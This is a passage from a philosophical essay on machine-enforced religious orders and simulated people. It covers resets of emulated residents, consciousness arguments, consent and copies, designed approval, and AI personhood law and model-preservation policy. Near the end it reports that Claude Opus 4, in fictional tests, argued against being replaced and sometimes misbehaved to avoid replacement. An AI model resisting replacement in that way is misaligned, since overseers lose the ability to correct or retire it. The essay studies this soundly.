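Founders have one more defence, based on what the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) as the non-identity problem. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, somebody else would have been born. Parfit asked how many people could truly say that they would exist even if nobody had invented railways. An order that shaped schooling, work and marriage would soon affect who was born, and after a few generations, probably nobody alive would have existed without it.

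A woman born in 2800 into a church whose rules are enforced by machines might want to leave and be unable to, yet still have a life well worth living. She might complain that the founders harmed her. They could reply that she would never have been born without their church, so founding it did not make her worse off. If harming people means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, the founders did not harm her.

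But this cannot excuse everything. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who are paid to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child has a life worth living and would not otherwise have existed, but the couple have surely done something wrong.

The woman's best reply is that she already exists when the machines stop her from leaving, and each time they do so they make her worse off than if they had let her go. The founders share the blame, just as someone who buries a bomb shares the blame when a child steps on it a century later. So the non-identity problem is at most a defence of the decision to found the order, not of its enforcement.

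She can also say that the founders had no right to decide her religion, whether or not their decision made her worse off. James Woodward defended this kind of reply with the example of an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline has still wronged him. Jefferson's objection has the same form, because he denied that the dead have authority over the living but did not claim that their laws always do harm.

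The argument from moral fallibility still applies in an altered form. If an open society would have contained different people with better lives, the fixed order has made the world worse, even if it is worse for nobody who exists. Parfit accepted this principle for cases where the same number of people would exist either way. If the order led to far more people living somewhat worse lives, the comparison would depend on how to weigh numbers against quality of life, which philosophers have not settled. It would also depend on whether open societies correct more errors than they make.

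The non-identity problem also creates a difficulty for founders who say they are fixing a doctrine for the sake of people who would otherwise grow up without it. If the founders succeeded, most of those people would never be born, so the founders would be replacing them with other people rather than rescuing them. The exception is a founder who believes that unbelievers suffer for ever in hell. He could say that he had prevented lives worse than never existing, though he would first have to show that the faith his order produced was the kind that saves.

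## What simulated people could suffer or lose

A woman who cannot leave her founders' church has grounds for complaint because the machines can harm her. A simulated woman would have the same grounds only if she were conscious or mattered morally for some other reason. If nobody in a simulated community is conscious, resetting it probably hurts no one, but the founders also haven't preserved a community of believers, at least not in the sense most religions care about. Founders who want living faith therefore cannot excuse resets by saying that the residents feel nothing.

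### Would they be conscious?

The best-known argument that a faithful emulation would be conscious comes from the philosopher Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Chalmers argues that two systems with the same functional organisation, in enough detail, will have the same experiences, whether their parts are neurons or silicon chips. A system's functional organisation is the pattern in which the states of its parts depend on one another and on outside input.

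To defend this, Chalmers supposes that it is false, so that a silicon copy of his brain would behave like him but feel nothing. He imagines replacing his neurons a few at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. His behaviour never changes, but at some point his experience has to disappear. If it vanished all at once, swapping a single neuron and its chip back and forth would switch a whole field of experience on and off, and no known law of nature has such a jump. If it faded, there would be someone halfway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only a tepid pink. His reasoning is unimpaired, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and has no way to find out. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the silicon copy would be conscious.

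Chalmers offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. Joe's reports can't settle the question, because with the chips he would say the same things whether or not his experience had faded. Mogensen's reply in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* assumes that the brain activity behind consciousness has a holistic structure, and he calls the need for this assumption the reply's greatest weakness. He also notes that Chalmers's principle leaves open whether anything except brain cells could have the right organisation.

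The philosopher John Searle thought that running a program could never be enough to produce a mind. In 1980 he imagined a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, arranged like the neurons of a Chinese speaker. The right answers come out, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Chalmers replies that it seems just as odd that 100 billion neurons should produce experience, yet they do. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) point out in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that even Searle saw no reason in principle why a machine could not understand a language. His view allows for a conscious artificial brain with the right physical powers, but not for a conscious community simulated on an ordinary server.

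The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory leads to a similar conclusion. It measures consciousness by how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, and the system it measures is the hardware, whatever program is running. Supporters such as Christof Koch conclude that even a perfect emulation on a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness, though a machine wired like a brain might have a good deal. Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because it allows systems that think and talk alike to differ enormously in how conscious they are. They believe a theory of consciousness should help explain why we talk about consciousness.

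Chalmers's imagined robot has a chip for every neuron, whereas a server has far fewer processors, each simulating many neurons in turn. Someone could accept his argument about the robot and still doubt that the server was conscious. In a book the following year, Chalmers extended the argument to such cases by gradually merging the separate parts until a single tiny demon runs around doing all their work. But each extension adds a step that critics can reject. The case for consciousness is still strong enough that nobody could responsibly run a simulated community on the assumption that its residents feel nothing.

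### Acting without knowing

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals, under which researchers should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse might need virtual painkillers even if nobody can prove that it feels pain. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he applied the same caution to people, and suggested that asking a human emulation whether it was conscious would give philosophers relevant evidence. But the answer would be hard to interpret, because a faithful copy of someone who says she is conscious will say so too.

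Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argued in 2023 that we owe some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and they suggested one in a thousand as the threshold. By that standard, even somebody who was 95% sure that Searle was right would have to take a human emulation's interests into account. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend a stricter rule, to avoid designing AI systems whose moral status is unclear. If founders applied it to emulations, they would not start a simulated community until somebody had settled the moral status of its members.

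Caution can count against making emulations, even if they would be treated well. Scanning a human brain would most likely destroy it, according to Live Science. If a living congregation agreed to be scanned to make its faith permanent, and the copies turned out not to be conscious, its members would have died for nothing. One can consistently treat emulations as if they were conscious while refusing to risk anyone's life on the assumption that they are.

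If simulated people have experiences like ours, it is hard to find a reason to give them less moral weight. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that two beings can differ in moral status only if they differ in some relevant way, and that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant. A theist might reply that God gives biological humans a higher status. They find this hard to assess, but suggest that a God who cares enough about people to give them souls might also give a soul to the right sort of artificial being.

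### A woman who changes her faith

Suppose Clara lives in a simulated community whose founders wanted to preserve their church. She is 30 when the controller saves a backup. At 32 she joins another faith. She then marries Daniel, has two children with him, and spends years writing a history of the community. By the time she is 40, so many others have left the church that the controller restores the backup, which causes nobody any pain. The server is now running a Clara who is 30, has never doubted her religion and does not know Daniel.

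Nothing in the restored Clara comes from the older one, and the controller could have started her from the file even if the older Clara had never existed. Her case therefore differs from amnesia, which would be the most reassuring way to describe it. A biological woman who forgot the last ten years after an accident would still be the same woman, and she would still have the body and brain that had lived through those years.

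A small change to the story makes the amnesia interpretation harder to believe. Suppose the controller starts the backup on a second server the day before shutting down the first, so that for a day there are two Claras, who could meet and argue about religion. Shutting down the first server would then look like killing the older Clara. It is hard to see why starting the backup a day after the shutdown, rather than a day before, would make the shutdown a loss of memory instead of a killing. Someone who believes in souls could say that Clara's soul moves to whichever copy is running, but would then have to say which copy had it while both were running.

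Religious founders may have wanted the reset partly for the good of Clara's soul. But if the older Clara has died, they ended her life while she was an apostate, which their own doctrine may consider the worst time to die. The restored Clara is a believer, but she had not left the church, so the founders have not brought anyone back to it.

If psychological connection is what matters in survival, as Parfit argued, then Clara's loss is a matter of degree. He discussed sleeping pills that make people forget their last half-hour awake. Few people would regard taking one as a kind of death. The restored Clara shares the older Clara's childhood, accent and temper, but none of the beliefs, loves or plans she acquired after 30. On Parfit's view, the reset would be far worse than the pill but probably not as bad as ordinary death, and an older backup would make it worse.

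Other philosophers think that identity can divide. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes Michael Cerullo's view that one person can branch into several copies, each continuing the original's consciousness. On this view, both Claras would be the same person as the 30-year-old Clara, and the reset would cut off one branch of her life. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a being that splits into five, one of whom is killed ten minutes later. This seems less tragic to them than the death of a being who had never split. Sandberg likewise told Live Science that emulations could have "partial deaths", in which they lose only the memories since their last backup.

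These examples are less comforting when the branches have diverged for years. After ten minutes, the four survivors have almost everything the dead copy had, but after ten years nobody else has Clara's marriage or her memories of her children. She also loses her future. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that it may be worse to destroy an artificial woman with a thousand years ahead of her than a biological one with ten. Clara does not age, so the controller may have taken centuries from her. The restored Clara will have those centuries instead, but that makes up for the loss only if she is the same person, or if it does not matter who gets them.

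### Children, marriages and unfinished work

Clara's children would be lost in a reset under any theory of identity. The backup does not contain them, so nobody could say that they have amnesia or that another branch of them survives. If 10,000 residents had 100 children a year and none of the children died, a ten-year reset would remove about 1,000 children. A rerun with different random numbers would almost certainly produce different children. The founders could avoid this by banning births, but a community that could not have children would lack much of what most churches try to pass on.

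The backup contains Daniel as he was before he fell in love with Clara. Because the controller has reset everybody, he is spared the pain of grief, but nobody is left who remembers the marriage, whereas a widower would remember his. If the controller had restored only Clara, Daniel would have watched his wife treat him as a stranger, and the children would have had a mother who did not know them.

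If Clara mainly wanted her community to have an accurate history, the controller could save her manuscript and give it to the restored residents. But they would learn from it why so many people had left the church, which the controller would presumably want to hide.

Storing the discarded community would limit these losses. For today's most advanced AI systems, Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the final state whenever somebody shuts one down, and suggest that spending about 0.1% of the budget on storage might be reasonable. If the controller did this, Clara, Daniel and the children would be more like people in a coma than people who had died, as long as somebody eventually woke them. The controller could use less storage by keeping only what is needed to recalculate the final state, which here would be the backup, the random numbers and any messages from outside. But recovering Clara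 this way would mean rerunning all ten years, including every illness and quarrel. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience, so the rerun would add to whatever the residents had suffered the first time.

### Pain, damage and confinement

Resets need not hurt the residents, but interrogating copies of them or testing their loyalty in frightening situations could. The forum post *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation* begins with a man who is seized, tortured, and then restored to a state as though the torture had never happened, and it fairly confidently calls this morally problematic. Deleting a copy after a painful test does not excuse the test either, because somebody was still in pain.

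Copying could multiply this suffering. If a controller tested 100 copies of each of 10,000 residents for an hour every month, the copies would undergo 12 million hours of testing a year, or nearly 1,400 person-years. The residents themselves would remember none of it. Even if the chance that the copies were conscious was only 10%, the expected amount of conscious experience under testing would be about 140 person-years. A controller would learn more by testing each copy differently, so most of the copies' experiences would still count separately even if, as some philosophers think, two exactly identical runs share a single experience.

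The first emulations might also go badly wrong. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed scans could produce brain-damaged people, whom researchers would have a duty to look after. It is unclear whether the researchers could store such a person while they tried to make a better version. Even healthy emulations could suffer from their surroundings. According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, virtual worlds may prove too boring for the minds inside them. The danger would be greater in a world whose founders designed it never to change.

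Residents would also depend completely on the controller. Bostrom and Shulman warn that somebody could imprison or mistreat digital minds inside a computer without anyone outside noticing, and suggest that such minds may need something like child protection services. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, similarly argues that the vulnerability of emulated minds is a problem of institutional design more than of individual ethics. A fixed order makes such institutions harder to design, because inspectors could give residents little protection without the power to stop a reset, and that power would create a new way for the order to end.

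The controller would also have to decide what to tell the residents. If they knew about the resets, they might live in fear of them. If they did not know, they would make plans for a future that the controller might erase, as Clara did when she had children. After a reset, they might also think they were living through a decade for the first time when the controller had already discarded several versions of it.

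### Can good lives make up for erasure?

*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that frequently resetting human minds, or testing them in some ways, would raise severe ethical problems. But it says that what harms an AI system may be very different from what harms a person, so it may be possible to design systems that this treatment would not harm. It adds that, in any case, we need to know what unscrupulous people could do.

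The reply is plausible for an artificial judge that wakes for an hour, rules on one case and has no attachments. It does not help the founders of Clara's community, whose residents are copied from human beings and form human attachments. Schwitzgebel and Garza mention the philosopher Christopher Grau's suggestion that AI systems might have a weaker sense of the boundary between one self and another. Residents like that might not mind being erased, but a marriage like Clara's might also mean little to them, and the founders would then have preserved a very different kind of church.

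Founders could instead argue that the residents' lives are good enough to justify the resets. In the kind of world Karnofsky hopes for, without hunger or disease, Clara's ten years might have been happier than almost any decade on Earth, and she did live them, even if nobody remembers. If only total well-being matters, the reset may have made nothing worse, because the server will go on running people who are just as happy. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to believe that what happens to particular people matters too.

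Most people think that parents who have given a child ten happy years may not then kill her and start again with another. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that people who create human-like AI would probably owe it more than they owe to human strangers, because their relationship to it would resemble a parent's to a child or a god's to a creature. If Schwitzgebel and Garza are right, the founders cannot excuse the reset by saying that Clara would never have existed without them.

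This defence is weakened because the founders could keep their church without deleting anyone. The controller could leave Clara, Daniel and everyone else running on the old server and start the backup on a new one, and the church would be just as stable. This would be expensive. In the earlier example, a controller that rejected 40 centuries to get ten acceptable ones would end up running 41 communities instead of one. It could reduce the cost by running the others slowly, or by storing them until computing power became cheaper. A founder who could afford this and still preferred to delete them would have to believe that it was better for Clara not to exist than to go on living in another faith.

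## Whether simulated people could consent

The reset would be easier to defend if Clara had consented to it. Doctors rely on patients' consent when they operate, and they have had to work out what makes it valid. At the trial of Nazi doctors in 1947, American judges drew up the Nuremberg Code, under which the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes.

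Another encyclopedia entry, also titled *Informed Consent*, lists the parts into which bioethicists usually divide consent. The person must receive the relevant facts, understand them, be mentally competent to decide, decide voluntarily, and then actually agree. The Nuremberg Code adds that a subject who feels unable to go on may end the experiment. That freedom matters even more in a simulated community, where a single decision could commit someone for centuries.

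### Four separate decisions

Founders would need Clara's agreement when they scanned her brain, when they started a copy, when they placed the copy in the community, and when they reset it. They would probably be tempted to cover all four steps with one form signed before the scan.

The scan is most like ordinary medicine. The biological Clara is an adult who can read about the risks, talk to outsiders and refuse. But nobody can tell her whether the copy will be conscious or whether it will be her. Patients accept operations with uncertain results, so her consent can still be valid as long as the founders admit how little they know. Pressure is a bigger worry, because she might not feel free to say no if her church taught that refusing the scan meant abandoning the faith, or if her whole family had already been scanned.

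Once Clara's file exists, anyone who has it can start a copy of her without her knowledge. Karnofsky warns of a world in which server owners are free to run whatever they like, including copies of anyone. Clara's consent to one copy would not cover a thousand copies, or one that somebody starts a century later for a purpose nobody had mentioned. A milder version of this problem arose in 1951, when doctors in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks's tumour without asking her. Laboratories around the world still grow them. That case is milder because growing more cells does not create anyone who could object, whereas each use of Clara's file may create a person who could.

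That person then has to decide whether to enter the community. She is in a weak position to refuse, because the controller runs everything she can see. If the alternative is being switched off, her agreement means no more than one given at gunpoint. The controller could also keep asking new copies of her until one agreed. If each copy had only a 10% chance of agreeing, and the controller deleted each one that refused and started another, it would have a 90% chance of getting a yes within 22 attempts. The copy who agreed would sincerely believe that nobody had pressed her. The controller would also learn from each refusal how to put the question better, so it would be experimenting on consent itself. Karnofsky notes that experiments on copies could lead to enormous abuse if informed consent were not well protected.

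The older Clara, who has left the church, has the most to lose from the reset. If a controller asked for her consent, she would usually refuse. Asking the restored Clara afterwards would be pointless, because she does not know what the older Clara had.

### Does the copy's memory of agreeing bind her?

Suppose the scan leaves the biological Clara unharmed. She signs the form, spends an afternoon in the scanner and goes home. Her copy wakes on a server, remembers signing the form, and learns that she will never return to her old life. The copy might complain that the biological Clara accepted this burden on her behalf without having to bear any of it.

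On the contrary view, the woman who signed was no stranger to the copy, who remembers reading the form and can recall her reasons for signing. A patient who wakes in pain after an operation cannot disown her consent by saying that the woman who signed felt fine. *Persons in Prospect* discusses Parfit's case of a dying man who talks by videophone to his exact replica on Mars. The replica promises to look after the man's wife and children and to finish his book. He can finish the book because he has all of the man's intentions. If intentions carry over to a copy, the decision to live in the community presumably does too. Clara also knew before the scan that two women would remember signing and that one of them would wake on the server.

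The original woman's consent is a good reason to expect many copies to agree when they wake. It may also mean that starting the copy did not wrong her, but it doesn't give the founders a right to keep her. A patient who agrees to a course of treatment can still stop it. If the copy is the woman who signed, she has that same right, and if she is someone else, she never agreed. Either way, the founders have to ask her again and accept a refusal.

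### A believer who asks to be restored

Now suppose that at 30, knowing about the resets, Clara writes to the controller and asks it to restore her if she ever leaves the church, whatever she says at the time. She is calm, well informed and sincere, and she thinks her soul is at stake.

Psychiatrists sometimes accept requests like this, which they call Ulysses contracts. A woman with bipolar disorder may know that she refuses treatment and spends her savings whenever she becomes manic. While she is well, she can ask her doctors to treat her during the next episode, even if she objects. Dutch law has recognised such contracts since 2008. They are defensible because the illness temporarily takes away her capacity to decide. When she recovers, she can remember at least some of the episode, judge whether the doctors were right, and cancel the contract if they were not.

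At 40, Clara still has the capacity to decide. She changed her mind over several years and can explain why. The restored Clara will certainly approve of the reset, but her approval is no evidence that it was right, because the controller chose the backup knowing that she would approve. Unlike the recovered patient, she cannot compare the two lives, because she remembers only one.

Some changes would be more like an illness. Bostrom and Shulman list protecting a person's ideals from corruption or momentary temptation as one benefit of being able to alter minds. If someone had hacked Clara's mind, or if she had renounced her faith during a week of panic, it would be reasonable to pause her while an independent doctor investigated. But somebody has to distinguish corruption from a change of mind, and founders who regard all apostasy as corruption would treat every departure as an emergency.

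Clara's letter resembles a case of Parfit's that Beck quotes in *Parfit and the Russians* (1989). A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates. He wants to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. If he loses his ideals, he wants her to think "that I cease to exist", and to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self. In middle age he asks, and she refuses. Parfit thinks she is right, because only the young man could release her from her promise, and he no longer exists.

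Beck objects that Parfit relies on one principle about promises but breaks another that he also holds, that people can bind only themselves by a promise. If the middle-aged Russian is a different self, the land is his, and the young man had no right to give it away. The objection is even stronger for Clara, who is disposing of a life rather than an estate. Her letter does not authorise the reset on either view, because if the woman of 40 is a different self, the woman of 30 has signed away somebody else's life, and if she is the same self, the controller made its promise to her and she can release the controller from it.

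Parfit could answer that selfhood is a matter of degree, so the younger Clara still has some claim. Beck uses the same point to support the later self. The Russian has lost his socialism but kept his memories and most of his character, so he too should have some say over a promise made to him. Twenty years will also have changed his wife, who may no longer be the person who promised. The founders would not have this last problem with a controller built never to change.

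If both Claras have some claim, the controller could honour part of the letter by showing it to the older Clara and asking her to wait a year and talk to a priest. If she still wanted to leave, the controller could let her go and run a restored Clara in the church on another server. The letter was meant to save the soul of the woman who left, and this would not do that, but deleting her would not do it either.

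### People who never agreed

Clara's children were born in the simulation and never consented to living there. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 1999 that bringing anyone into existence raises the same problem. She imagines a rich man who wants to share his wealth with the people of a nearby island but cannot communicate with them, so he drops cubes of gold worth $5 million each from a plane. One cube breaks a man's arm. The man may be better off overall, and even glad, but he still seems to have a complaint. A rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm to save him from something worse, but not just to make him rich. Parents are more like the man in the plane, because a child who does not yet exist is in no danger that they could rescue it from. Shiffrin does not conclude that nobody should have children, but she thinks parents may owe their children more than people usually suppose.

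The obvious reply is that parents also create people without their consent, and few people blame them. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* makes this reply about digital minds. Since nobody can decide whether to be born, somebody else has to consent for the newcomer, as parents do implicitly and an ethics committee could do explicitly. Whoever consents must be thinking mainly of the newcomer's interests, not the experiment's success.

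The founders would find that condition hard to meet, since they want new members to keep their church going. Many parents also hope that their children will carry on the faith. But a parent's power fades as the child grows up, and the child can usually leave and will probably outlive them. A controller that never aged could still reset Clara's son when he was 400. The comparison with parents, like the non-identity problem, may therefore excuse the founders for creating him, but not for holding him there.

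### People designed to approve

Founders could try to avoid every objection by designing residents who liked the order and did not mind resets. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended making artificial people who enjoy serving us. If an engineer designs a woman to love doing laundry and gives her plenty of it, she gets what she wants from life. Someone else chose her tastes, but nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that shape their own. The engineer also did not take away some other ambition, because she never had one.

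Schwitzgebel and Garza replied in 2020 with the example of a spacecraft that has a human-like mind and longs to fly into the Sun for the sake of science. It would die happy, but they think its makers would have given it too low an opinion of its worth. They propose that anyone who makes an AI with human-level moral status should give it self-respect and the freedom to explore other values, including values its makers reject. Petersen's launderer might have both and go on washing clothes, but it is harder to imagine a resident who had both and did not mind losing her marriage and children.

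Bostrom and Shulman take a position between these two. They do not think it is generally wrong to give AI systems particular motives, and they say any AI able to judge its own creation should be likely to approve of it. But they would avoid making a mind likely to be miserable, even if it approved, because its makers could have engineered the approval. They also warn that people could exploit consent without designing a mind to give it. If only one volunteer in a million was willing to accept permanent resets, someone could fill a city with a million copies of her, all of whom had consented.

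People can come to approve of bad conditions. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when they adjust to a lack of options without the person noticing. Martha Nussbaum described an Indian woman, Vasanti, who stayed for years with a husband who beat her, partly because she thought abuse was a woman's lot. Nussbaum concluded that people's satisfaction is a poor measure of how well others treat them. She would ask what they are really able to do, including whether they can form their own idea of a good life and think critically about it.

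One test for sour grapes, where people stop wanting what they cannot have, is to make the option available and see whether they take it. Designed residents would pass this test. They would stay even if the controller opened the gates, because their makers had fixed what they wanted as well as what they could get. Nussbaum's question is more useful here because it distinguishes a designed resident from a nun. Both may decline to leave, but the nun can think seriously about leaving and might one day do it.

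Religious parents also shape beliefs before a child can agree, and some try hard to keep other ideas away. The main difference seems to be that parents can teach a child a creed but cannot choose how she will weigh an objection to it 20 years later, while a designer might be able to choose both. About 15% of Amish children do not join the church. If each child of a designed population had the same chance of leaving, the probability that the first 100 would all stay would be about 1 in 11 million. A community that nobody ever left might simply be a very good place to live, but it should be examined closely.

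Designing a simulated person's values and shaping a child's through upbringing differ in degree. Designing someone to enjoy ritual might restrict her less than raising her in a sealed compound would. A reasonable standard for both is whether she could come to reject what her makers or parents gave her, and act on that rejection.

AI companies already shape minds, or something like minds, in this way. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a new "constitution" for its model Claude (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). In it, Anthropic compares shaping Claude to raising a child, but notes that it has much more influence than a parent and a commercial motive. The company hopes that Claude will endorse the constitution's values on reflection, and wants to hear about it if Claude does not. It leaves open what sort of consent Claude can give to research on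 it. Because Anthropic trains Claude on the document, Claude's endorsement would be weak evidence that the values were right or that Claude had freely accepted them.

### Safeguards that loosen the order

Founders who took consent seriously could let residents leave, tell them the truth about the resets, admit outside inspectors, provide independent advocates, and give residents a right to be stored or moved instead of erased. Each of these measures would make the order less stable.

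To leave a community, a simulated person needs another server whose owner will run her and money to pay for it, so a real option to leave has to include both. If 2% of residents left each year and nobody replaced them, half the community would be gone in 34 years. Those who stayed might be more devout on average, because the doubters would have left. But former members could write home, and the founders would have to decide whether to censor their letters.

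The controller cannot properly inform residents and also protect them from the arguments that had persuaded people to leave. Anyone deciding whether to stay would want to know how many earlier versions of her community the controller had discarded, and why. An honest answer would include those arguments.

Advocates, like inspectors, would need the power to stop a reset. They would speak for the older Clara and for people who could not speak for themselves. Gizmodo quotes Sandberg's warning that an emulation might have rights but be unable to express its wishes. If an advocate had a 10% chance of stopping any given reset, there would be a 98.5% chance of stopping at least one over the 40 rejected centuries of the earlier example. Hearings would also take time. If the community ran a thousand times faster than the outside world, a hearing that took a month outside would last more than 80 years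 for the residents unless somebody paused them.

The founders give up least by granting the right to be stored or moved, which has some support in legal theory. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that if some future AI systems counted as natural persons, American law would usually permit a reversible shutdown that saved a dangerous system's weights and state, subject to regular safety reviews, but that permanent deletion might be a problem. They justify the shutdown as protecting people from catastrophic harm. A peaceful change of religion threatens no such harm, so their argument would not support storing Clara against her will, even temporarily. If she did choose storage, someone would have to be obliged to wake her, and once awake she could tell the restored Clara what had happened.

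An order with all of these safeguards would last only as long as enough residents wanted it to, as an ordinary church does.

### What law and company policy say

Nobody has to ask an AI system for consent today. Since 2022, legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills to deny AI systems legal personhood, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them (AI Frontiers, *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, 2026). Tennessee's law excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person" (AI Law Wiki, *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*, 2026). In the Missouri House of Representatives, *HB 1769* would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient for all purposes of state law and barring them from being anyone's spouse.

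These measures do not seem to have been written with emulated people in mind, and no law appears to address emulated people specifically, but some of the wording could still cover them. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* begins its definition of AI with software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions, including learning or problem solving". A court might decide that this described Clara. She would then have no legal personality with which to refuse a reset, and under a rule like Missouri's her marriage to Daniel would not exist.

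Supporters of the bills have practical reasons. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software. AI Frontiers opposes blanket bans but accepts that a company could use legal rights for AI to create huge numbers of voters. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that personhood requires consciousness and that the architecture of current artificial neural networks makes them unlikely to be conscious. They do not rule out artificial consciousness, so their argument need not apply to an emulation that reproduced the workings of a human brain.

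The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises the laws for having no expiry date and not requiring a review of the science. It suggests a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that scientific understanding has changed. A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, so the article overstates the case when it says the laws close the question permanently. But emulated people without rights would have no vote on repeal.

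Company policy goes a little further than the law. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model before retiring it and record its preferences, though it does not promise to act on them. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. When the policy came out, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that he had seen nothing comparable from other AI companies.

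One reason for the policy was that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 had argued against being taken offline and replaced, especially by a model with different values. When the scenario left it no other way to avoid being replaced, it sometimes misbehaved. Nobody knows whether this behaviour reflected anything like a wish to survive or only imitated human writing.

A similar policy would not protect Clara, because saved weights preserve a model as it was when its training ended, without anything it was told in later conversations. The equivalent for Clara would be the backup from when she was 30, which the controller keeps anyway. She would need somebody to save her as she was at 40 and to act on what she said in the interview.
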